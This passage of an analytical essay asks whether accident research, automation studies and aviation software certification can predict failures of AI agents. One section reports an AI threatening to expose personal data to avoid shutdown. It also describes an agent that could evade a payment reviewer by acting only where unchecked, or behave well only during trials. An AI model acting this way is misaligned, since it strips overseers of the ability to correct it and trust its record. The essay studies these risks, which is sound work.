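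Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations are not a real test of Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. The researchers who studied carriers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Dulac and colleagues quote La Porte and a co-author, who wrote that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and have relatively stable processes. Dulac and colleagues add that carriers went through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years.

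Few agent deployments have these advantages. A vendor may replace the underlying model within months, so what a supervisor has learned about how it behaves can soon be out of date. Most users also have no period of practice. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment. Carrier crews are inexperienced too, but they learn from petty officers with long service. Few firms could have staff with comparable experience of agents, and a supervisor's attention also fades.

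A good safety record may not last. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories, in which such a record makes people complacent and they gradually depart from written procedures to save time. This does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination that they are no longer prepared for. A firm whose agent has paid invoices correctly for a year might be similarly unprepared if the agent failed and nobody remembered how to check a supplier's account.

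### Evidence that would count against the view

A few years without a system accident would not refute the view, because Perrow expected such accidents to be rare. Leveson and colleagues tried to test his theory by comparing industries. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous part of his chart, yet airliners have a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining is lower on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. Perrow can answer that most mining accidents come from the failure of a single part, which his theory doesn't cover. That defence is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test with overall accident rates.

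A better test would compare agents that use the same model for similar work with similar hazards. Researchers would avoid Perrow's circularity by scoring each design for complexity and coupling before counting any accidents. If the complex, tightly coupled deployments had no more system accidents than the simple ones, the view would lose much of its support. Such scoring seems possible, since Perrow cites a 1999 study in which Wolf and Berniker measured both properties in the petroleum industry and found support for his theory.

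The size of the largest accidents would also be informative. If firms kept connecting agents to each other and to live systems, and failures still stayed local, the argument about cascades would look weak. Something similar happened on 1 January 2000, when many computers could not handle the new date. Engineers had repaired many systems in advance, but the remaining failures did not set each other off. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

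## The view that the record is a poor guide

Some researchers think the accident record could mislead people about AI agents, perhaps by leading them to underestimate the risk, whereas Perrow's theory led him to overestimate the risk from the Y2K computer bug.

Proponents of this view rely on three arguments that people often treat as one. The immaturity argument is that agents still fail often and at random, while the accident record describes machines that already worked nearly all the time. The generality argument is that an agent with open-ended tools has no operating envelope and no worst case that engineers can estimate, as an autopilot does. The purpose argument is that an agent might pursue its own goals or behave differently when watched, which no valve or autopilot does.

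If immaturity is the only problem, agents will have many accidents for now and may follow the expected shift once they improve. If the generality argument is right, the accident rate in one kind of work is little help in predicting the rate in another. If the purpose argument is right, even a long run without accidents could be misleading.

### Failures that are still common

Certification in aviation and nuclear power requires systems to behave consistently, fail predictably and limit the harm when they fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured agents against similar standards and found that two years of gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

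Bainbridge's mechanism depends on failures being rare. Suppose an employee gives an agent 20 tasks a day, or about 5,000 a year. If the agent fails at one task in 20, the employee sees about one failure every working day and has good reason to keep checking. If it fails at one in 5,000, the employee sees about one failure a year, and will probably be as out of practice as Bainbridge's operator when that failure happens.

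Frequent errors also make interaction accidents harder to see. As long as an agent regularly misreads requests or deletes the wrong file, most of its accidents will come from a single part failing.

Agents improve unevenly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how an agent can match or outperform people at some tasks and fail badly at others. The immaturity argument will therefore probably stop applying one task at a time. A firm's agent might become reliable enough at paying invoices for the expected shift to apply, while remaining erratic at negotiating contracts. Staff who have stopped checking the invoices may then stop checking the contracts too.

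The argument is also a weak reason to discard the accident record, because older technologies were also unreliable at first. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines and early aviation among the industries where firms neglected safety to compete, until regulators made them bear the costs. These industries may be better guides to today's agents than modern airliners, though their accident data are likely much poorer.

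### No envelope and no known worst case

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, gives the clearest version of the generality argument. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) lists what engineers need before they can trust a device that must work the first time. They must know exactly what it should do in every situation they care about, and what conditions it will face. They also need a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its components. They then run tests that produce plenty of data, so that any mismatch with the model reveals something they have overlooked. His former colleagues built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe this way, and it worked even though they could not rehearse its flight through the sun's outer atmosphere.

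Byrnes then imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for Amazon's later cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that could invent one would be valuable because nobody could have specified the business in advance.

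Byrnes is writing about future AI, but existing agents raise a milder form of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues examine the European Union's AI Act, which requires systems it classes as high-risk to be accurate. An agent that allocates housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to measure its accuracy against.

Even a small task can lack a clear envelope. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where the task was nearly the same but different people were making requests, the same system lost more than $1,000,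 gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

One answer is to specify the conditions in which an agent should work, as makers of self-driving cars already do when they define a car's operational design domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says assessors could do the same for general AI, and that it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a model for every conceivable task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says testers could also require declared operating conditions for agents in military command, although the comparison with cars has limits. A firm can also choose a domain-specific agent, which supports a limited range of tasks, over a general-purpose one that can edit files, run commands and use the internet, a distinction made in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and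 Safety* (2026).

This answer works well for the agent that pays invoices. To that extent, the generality argument is about how firms choose to use agents, not about AI itself. But narrowing an agent also removes much of what makes it attractive, so many firms may not do it.

A firm could instead leave the agent general and specify only what it must never do. Byrnes replies that a capable AI trying to get things done will find loopholes in the letter of any list of prohibitions, and that if it reliably obeyed their spirit, a long list would add nothing to "Don't do bad things." This objection is strong against written instructions but weaker against limits outside the agent, such as a bank that refuses payments to unlisted accounts. However, someone has to foresee the harm to set such a limit. According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), no training can cover every situation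 a general-purpose robot will meet, so designers should build safety in from the start.

Industrial engineers did not always know the worst case either, as the Therac-25 overdoses showed, so the difference between industrial machines and agents is partly one of degree. A factory robot can strike only what is within its reach, whereas an agent can affect more systems each time someone gives it another password.

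### Machines that work against their supervisors

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the purpose argument by contrasting AI with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. The damage from a crash "remains passive", however severe it is. Nuclear contamination is hard to contain, but it isn't trying to spread.

His argument concerns AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans, and understands how gaining power over people would affect those plans. If such an AI's objective differs from what its developers intended, it has a reason to acquire money, access and freedom from interference, which would help it achieve almost any objective. It also has a reason to avoid correction, since people who understood its objective would try to change the objective or switch the AI off. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI need not want power in a human sense to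 behave this way, because keeping options open is an effective strategy for many goals.

Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he described as highly unstable, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. A more modest form of the argument applies to ordinary deployments, and researchers have seen early signs of the behaviour it describes. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in one simulated company, Claude threatened to reveal personal information to prevent its shutdown.

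If an agent can tell when someone is watching, the catch rate depends on the agent as well as the supervisor. Suppose a clerk reviews 90% of an agent's payments and spots every wrong one among them. The clerk catches about nine in ten wrong payments if the agent makes them at random, but none if the agent diverts money only through payments the clerk will skip. A clean review log is evidence of safety for an ordinary machine, but for this agent it would be equally consistent with theft.

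The accident record contains little to compare with an agent that deceives its supervisor, partly by design. Airbus's figures, for example, leave out sabotage, which such deception resembles more than it does a mechanical fault. Perhaps the nearest mechanical precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software fully reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. But engineers wrote the software to do this, so the purpose was theirs. Firms' experience with fraud by their own employees may be a better guide.

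Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They also argue that organisations extend trust gradually, so if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job. This is persuasive for an agent that misunderstands its instructions, but less so for one that behaves well during the early jobs because it recognises them as trials. They regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether detection improves faster than concealment.

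### How the arguments change as agents improve

The immaturity argument should weaken as agents improve and make fewer random mistakes. The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues already leaves out models released after early 2026.

The same progress could strengthen the other two arguments. Firms will give better agents more kinds of work and more access, which makes an envelope harder to define. Carlsmith's argument depends on agents being able to plan ahead and recognise their situation, and these skills are useful for almost any task.

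Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, distinguish capability failures, in which an assistant lacks a skill, from goal-related failures, in which a capable assistant pursues the wrong goal. More skill fixes capability failures but can make goal-related failures worse. In their example, a scheduling assistant has learned to book restaurants because its user liked meeting there. Then a pandemic begins, and the user would rather not meet in restaurants. A less capable assistant would just make bad bookings, while a more capable one might also be good at persuading the user to go.

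Whether the accident record becomes a better guide depends on the agent. For a narrow agent with fixed tools, immaturity may be the main obstacle, and the record should become more useful as the agent becomes more reliable. For a general agent with wide access, the record could become less useful.

### Borrowed practices that turn into ritual

Some sceptics think that copying the safety practices of older industries could do harm. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a forum post, reviews what AI companies might learn from aircraft carriers and hospitals. Its writer notes that mistakes tend to show up quickly in those places, but less so in AI research. One hospital programme reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The writer found this hard to believe, partly because the count depended on what the hospital regarded as standard care.

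A commenter on the post argued that most practices from aviation and medicine would not transfer. Checklists help pilots and surgeons because people understand the work well enough to know what belongs on the list. If a company imports an expensive practice that doesn't fit its work, staff find that it takes time and prevents nothing they can see, so they skip steps. When nothing goes wrong, skipping steps becomes normal, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The company can still point to the practice as proof that it is careful. The commenter made exceptions for reporting mistakes without fear of blame and for training junior crew to challenge a captain.

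Gabriel and colleagues give a technical reason to expect the record to be a poor guide to AI agents. Safety methods for software assume that people wrote the rules that control it. When a model learns its behaviour instead, engineers struggle to check that behaviour for gaps or trace an error to a particular part of the model.

The safety case is a useful test of the commenter's argument. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that work on safety cases for AI often uses the term without following the practice. This work mostly relies on tests of finished models that found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers also rely on the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues warn that the AI approach could lead to "paper safety", in which documents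 merely confirm what a company has already decided.

They share the commenter's fear of ritual but blame it on borrowing the practices only in part. Some of what they recommend doesn't require a full understanding of the model. For example, developers could change how they train it to limit its ability to help with weapons, and managers could weigh the risks of a design that obscures its reasoning before anyone builds it. The commenter's objection applies better to practices that need a detailed understanding of how failures arise. One way to tell the two kinds of practice apart is to ask whether a practice has ever delayed a release or changed a design.

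### Whether every technology looks new

Defenders of the accident record can reply that people have called every new technology unlike the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this reply when they call arms races an old problem with familiar remedies. A critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they move from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI belongs with past technologies, which does not follow. Many readers accept their economic argument but not their views on safety, according to a later essay in the same series, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

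The reply is strongest against the immaturity argument, since steamboats were unreliable too. It only partly answers the generality argument, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest. Regulators could hold self-driving car companies to account because a crash is easy to attribute, and Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Social media companies faced less pressure because researchers still dispute what harm their recommendation algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An agent that pays invoices is probably closer to transport, while one that advises managers on promotions is probably closer to social media.

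The reply is weakest against the purpose argument, because the history of exaggerated claims about novelty includes no machine that hid its behaviour from its operators. A new hazard can also justify a new method, as nuclear power did. According to Feakins and colleagues, the safety case began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rises adopted it later.

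## How well the claimed shift is established for industrial automation itself

The three views differ on how well the accident record applies to AI agents, but they mostly assume that the expected shift happened in industry. Experiments can test part of that assumption by showing how people cope when automation they rely on fails. Accident counts can test another part by showing whether accidents became rarer or more severe as the machines changed.

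### Laboratory evidence

Bainbridge argued that people who only watch a machine are badly placed to take over from it. The main quantitative test of this idea is a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). It concluded that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine work but makes the results worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom worked on the meta-analysis, defend this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

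The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Automation can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, that could mean flagging a symptom, suggesting a diagnosis, recommending a treatment and running the infusion pump. The researchers counted one system as more automated than another if it covered a later stage or did more of the work within a stage.

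The experiments measured different things, such as how quickly people identified a fault or how accurate their decisions were, so the researchers compared rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by performance, treating versions as tied in performance if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. For example, tau is about 0.82 if the most automated of three versions did best and the other two tied. The researchers averaged tau across the experiments.

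| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine work | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.337 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence of harm after a failure is weaker. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. If they had tested for effects in either direction, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance would have been about 6% for performance after a failure and 10% for awareness, both above the usual 5% threshold.

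The harm was greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. This would matter for AI agents, which both choose actions and carry them out.

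Rankings also leave out the size of an effect. An aid that saves an hour a day and one that saves a minute can have the same tau. The meta-analysis therefore cannot show whether the losses after a failure outweigh the gains in routine work, which determines the expected loss.

### Professional operators

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, reported the best-known contrary result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). In a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant, licensed operating crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief valves, both manually and with three increasingly automated versions of a computer aid. In each scenario, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

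As automation increased, the crews' performance did not get measurably worse, their workload did not change, and their awareness of the situation improved. If the lumberjack effect held, they should have coped worst with the most automated version.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the aid itself never failed. The faulty valve belonged to the plant, and it would be no surprise if a better aid for handling faults helped crews handle one. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. It had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a real difference. The awareness test asked operators afterwards which readings had been important, and an experienced operator might know that without knowing whether a particular valve was open. The operators'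 own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and still found no difference in response time or task performance. They calculated that the analysis now had a 94% chance of detecting a real effect. This largely answers the objection about the number of crews, but not the one about what failed.

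That objection is a fair criticism of the test, though it may matter less for understanding accidents. In many accidents, a sensor or a piece of equipment fails first and the automation responds as its designers intended. On Air France 447, the probes iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The simulator study resembles that kind of accident more closely than does an experiment in which the aid stops working. The study does not cover automation that does the wrong thing, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where flight software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

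Few other studies have tested professionals, and their results are inconclusive. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes an earlier simulator experiment that did measure routine work. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure. But the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. In a different study, operators supervised a simulated plant that could start itself up from cold to half power. Experts examined 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track of the process, but performance had not declined as expected.

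Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) also examines the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Only two of these tested professionals at their own work. Airline pilots did better in routine flying with more automation, while air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. The study of controllers seems to be the only one of the four that measured performance after a failure. There is therefore little evidence either way on whether professionals show the lumberjack effect.

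Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic question, whether "degree of automation" is a single quantity outside the laboratory. Experts had sorted six nuclear scenarios into high and low automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by measuring how often and for how long interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices acted. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. Several airlines had a similar problem. They began with a policy that defined fixed levels of automation, then dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single order from low to high.

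The laboratory result may be more relevant to AI agents than the simulator study, because most users of agents have more in common with students who supervise an aid after a few hours of learning the task than with licensed reactor crews.

### Rarer accidents

In the experiments, the researchers decided when the automation would fail, so the results don't measure how often it fails in real use. Accident rates depend on both how often automation fails and how people respond. For airliners, the rate fell from 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights for the earliest jets to 0.04 for fly-by-wire ones. That drop is too large to be chance, but it is not enough to show that automation was the cause.

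The best evidence that automation prevents accidents is that each new technology reduced the kind of accident it was designed to prevent. Airbus reports that fatal crashes into terrain became 87% less frequent with the generation of jets that introduced electronic navigation displays and benefited from terrain warnings. Fatal accidents from loss of control in flight became 91% less frequent with the next generation, which introduced fly-by-wire. No fly-by-wire jet has had a fatal accident of this kind in the past decade. At the previous generation's rate of 0.06 per million flights, fly-by-wire jets would have had about one in 2025 alone, when they made 21 million flights.

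Terrain warnings give pilots information, while fly-by-wire protection acts on the controls. In the laboratory, this kind of automation seemed to do the most harm when it failed, but fly-by-wire protection still appears to have prevented many more accidents than it caused.

But each new generation of aircraft brings many changes at once. Newer jets have better engines and younger airframes. In the 1980s, just as the first jets with electronic displays entered service, airlines introduced crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and challenge one another. Regulators learned from each crash. Airlines that can afford new aircraft may also spend more on training and maintenance, which would improve newer jets' safety records whatever their automation.

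Accident rates seem to depend a great deal on the owner. According to In Travel Report (2026), airlines that belong to IATA had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, while non-members had 3.09. These figures include non-fatal accidents, so they are not directly comparable with Airbus's fatal accident rates, but the fourfold gap is about as wide as the one between the last two generations of jet.

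Rates for individual aircraft models have a similar problem. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports fatal hull losses per million departures. A fatal hull loss is an accident that kills someone and destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

| Aircraft | Airbus's generation | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| MD-11 | Third: electronic displays | 1.86 |
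| 737-600 to 737-900 | Third: electronic displays | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | Third: electronic displays | 0.27 |
| A320 family, excluding the newer "neo" versions | Fourth: fly-by-wire | 0.07 |

Accident rates for two aircraft of the same generation can therefore differ by a factor of 23. The MD-11 now flies only cargo, and many of those still flying are old, which probably explains part of the gap. The older A320s and the 737-600 to 737-900 are a fairer comparison, since airlines use them for much the same flights, and their rates are almost equal. The A320 entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so this comparison probably understates the benefit of fly-by-wire. Airbus's comparison by generation may overstate it, because the older generation includes aircraft like the MD-11.

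The 737 MAX does not fit a pattern of steady improvement either. It is a newer version of the 737 with an extra automatic function, but its crash rate is more than three times that of the version it replaced. That rate is based on only two crashes and will fall as the aircraft flies more. Airbus, which made most of the fly-by-wire jets flying today, puts the MAX in the same generation as designs from the 1980s.

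A convincing test would compare similar airlines flying similar routes in the same years with different amounts of automation. Airlines do not assign aircraft in a way that allows this comparison, and fatal accidents are so rare that the test would need many years of data.

Outside aviation, the evidence is much weaker. The risk per robot seems to have fallen in Layne's data, but fences, interlocks and workplace rules may have improved over the same period. There are also so few deaths that a change of two or three could be chance. The CSB's counts of releases from process plants are too recent and too crude to show a trend. A list of the largest losses would also be hard to interpret. Larger plants hold more flammable material and cost more to rebuild, so the worst fires could become more expensive even if automation had no effect.

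### More severe accidents

Airliner accidents have not become more severe on average. Boeing's totals since 1959 allow a comparison of the last ten years with all earlier years.

| | 1959–2015 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1,913 | 306 |
| Fatal accidents | 614 | 31 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 32% | 10% |
| Deaths on board | 29,319 | 1,115 |
| Deaths on board per fatal accident | 48 | 36 |

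Both measures of severity fell. The recent figures leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, but including it would raise deaths per fatal accident only to 42. The average also fell on passenger flights alone, from 59 deaths to 44, so cargo flights, which carry few people, do not explain the decline. Between the last two decades, the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%, while the rate of all accidents fell by 35%.

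Some of this may reflect changes in how people record accidents. If airlines now report minor damage such as tail strikes more thoroughly, the share of accidents that are fatal will fall even if flying is no safer. Deaths per fatal accident are less affected by reporting changes, but they depend on a small number of large crashes. IATA recorded only one more fatal accident in 2025 than in 2024, yet deaths on board rose from 244 to 394.

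The expected shift could still hold for a narrower group of accidents, those in which automation fails and nobody recovers control. These may be worse than ordinary accidents, as Air France 447 was. Checking this would require separating them from the rest and comparing them over time, because averages for all accidents cannot show it. Those averages are also a poor guide to the worst possible accident, which in aviation depends mainly on how many people are aboard and what lies beneath the flight path.

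The robot record cannot test this claim at all. Layne counted only deaths, so his figures do not show how many accidents people survived.

### Shares and rates

Claims that interaction accidents are increasing often rest on shares of accidents, which can make a declining problem look like a growing one. In Airbus's figures for the last 20 years, loss of control was the largest category of fatal accident, at 32%, ahead of crashes into terrain at 18%. Its rate nevertheless fell by 72%, while the rate of crashes into terrain fell by 94%.

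Suppose an industry starts with 100 loss-of-control accidents and 100 crashes into terrain a year, and the number of flights stays constant. After those two declines, the yearly counts are 28 and 6. Loss of control has risen from 50% of the total to 82%, although it kills far fewer people than before. Interaction accidents can gain share in the same way when engineers make parts more reliable.

Airbus's categories describe what happened to the aircraft, such as running off a runway, and not why, so they do not measure interaction. Failure of a system or component was the main category in only 5% of fatal accidents over the 20 years. The other 95% were not necessarily interaction accidents, since many could have involved bad weather or a pilot's mistake in which automation had no part. Parts also still break, as in November 2025, when the left engine of a 34-year-old MD-11 cargo jet came off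 during takeoff in Louisville, Kentucky, and 14 people died.

The robot deaths in Layne's data are similarly ambiguous. If the robot that struck the victim was operating as programmed, the death was an interaction accident. Many such deaths would show that interaction accidents are common among robot deaths, but not that their share has grown.

To establish a real increase, investigators would need to classify accidents by cause in the same way over several decades and report interaction accidents per million flights, or per plant or robot. A rise in that rate would mean that automation was creating new danger faster than engineers were removing it. If the rate fell while interaction accidents became a larger share of all accidents, the expected shift would be true as its supporters usually state it, but flying would still have become safer.

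## Certification, randomness and evidence that rare failures are rare

Accident rates describe aircraft already in service. Before an aircraft carries passengers, a regulator must judge from other evidence whether it will be safe enough, and much of that evidence now concerns software. AI agents usually enter use without such approval. Whether they could get it depends on what engineers can show about a learned system in advance and how many tests it takes to show that a rare failure is rare.

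### How regulators approve flight software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a system that meets this target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. They did not think the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

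Software makers do not have to prove that their code meets this number. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement excludes software faults. Instead, makers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA issued in 2011 and that its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to comply with FAA regulations.

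1. Safety engineers decide how much harm a failure of the software could do, and this sets its level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects.
2. Developers write down what the software "shall" do, and break these requirements into finer ones until each corresponds to a piece of code.
3. They test every requirement and check which parts of the code the tests ran. Code that no test ran points to a missing test or a missing requirement.
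4. They give the regulator evidence for each objective at that level. If they later change the software, they analyse what the change could affect and verify those parts again.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their criticism of the earlier edition, DO-178B. They summarise its position as being that software needs a very low failure probability but nobody can prove it has one, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They acknowledge that some people called this a caricature. However, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard openly offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

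Littlewood and Strigini think careful development can support some confidence that a program contains no dangerous fault, but not a particular failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours. The low accident rate of fly-by-wire jets suggests that the development process works well, but that evidence took decades of airline service to gather.

### Approved software in a new context

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known case of approved software killing people. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. The function that pushed the planes' noses down was ordinary programmed code, and it responded to faulty sensor readings as its designers had specified.

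According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the function's successful use in the KC-46, an existing military tanker, was sufficient evidence. But the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

Littlewood and Strigini had warned against this kind of inference in 1993. They argued that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The FAA's guidance does not allow makers to reuse software simply because it has flown before. They must review its history, resolve any related safety problems, and check that its approved level is high enough for the new aircraft. That last check depends on correctly judging how much harm a failure could do in the new setting.

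The setting an AI agent works in changes far more often than that of an aircraft function. Each new customer, tool or set of instructions is in effect a new installation, but a small firm is unlikely to review it as one.

### What a learned component lacks

DO-178C starts from written requirements, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training data. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that people also cannot interpret the component's parameters, so engineers cannot link a requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it.

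Test coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. If tests run 60% of the branches in an ordinary program, engineers know that 40% remain untested. In a neural network, every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage even though engineers learn almost nothing from it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs of learned components are neither random nor unpredictable, because similar inputs produce consistent responses. A small network with fixed parameters, running on fixed hardware, can be as repeatable as an autopilot. But AI agents both lack a full specification and are nondeterministic, partly because a language model normally generates its words with some randomness.

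So far, regulators have dealt with learned components mainly where a failure would do little harm. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. It is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the conditions in which the network would operate, its training and its test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance. Collins could also compare the network with an existing algorithm, but the developer of an agent that negotiates contracts would have no equivalent.

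The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun with general rules, while the FAA has begun with individual projects. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components trained on labelled examples before use, and none at the two highest levels. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA has left generative AI, including language models, for later.

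The joint technical standard for learned components, ED-324, is running late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group writing it, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report for mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that developers also use for language models.

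*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* develops a safety argument for a neural network at level A, the level for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence. Aviation, the industry with the most developed rules, therefore has no settled way to approve a language-model agent.

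### How many tests it takes

Engineers who cannot trace a model's behaviour to requirements can still test it and count its failures. A simple calculation shows how much they can learn this way.

If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

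The last column below imagines a firm that gives its agent 5,000 tasks a year and notices every failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About three weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 600 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 600,000 years |

A single failure along the way raises the 3 million trials to about 4.7 million.

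Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for flight software at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years on average to see it fail once, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that at first failed on 98% of inputs and, after testers had removed more bugs, on fewer than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults seldom cause failures.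 In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also argued that a person with no prior opinion of a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Any greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developers designed the program. DO-178C supplies some of that knowledge for ordinary flight software. Less of it is available for learned models, so developers have to rely more on tests, which cannot support claims of such high reliability.

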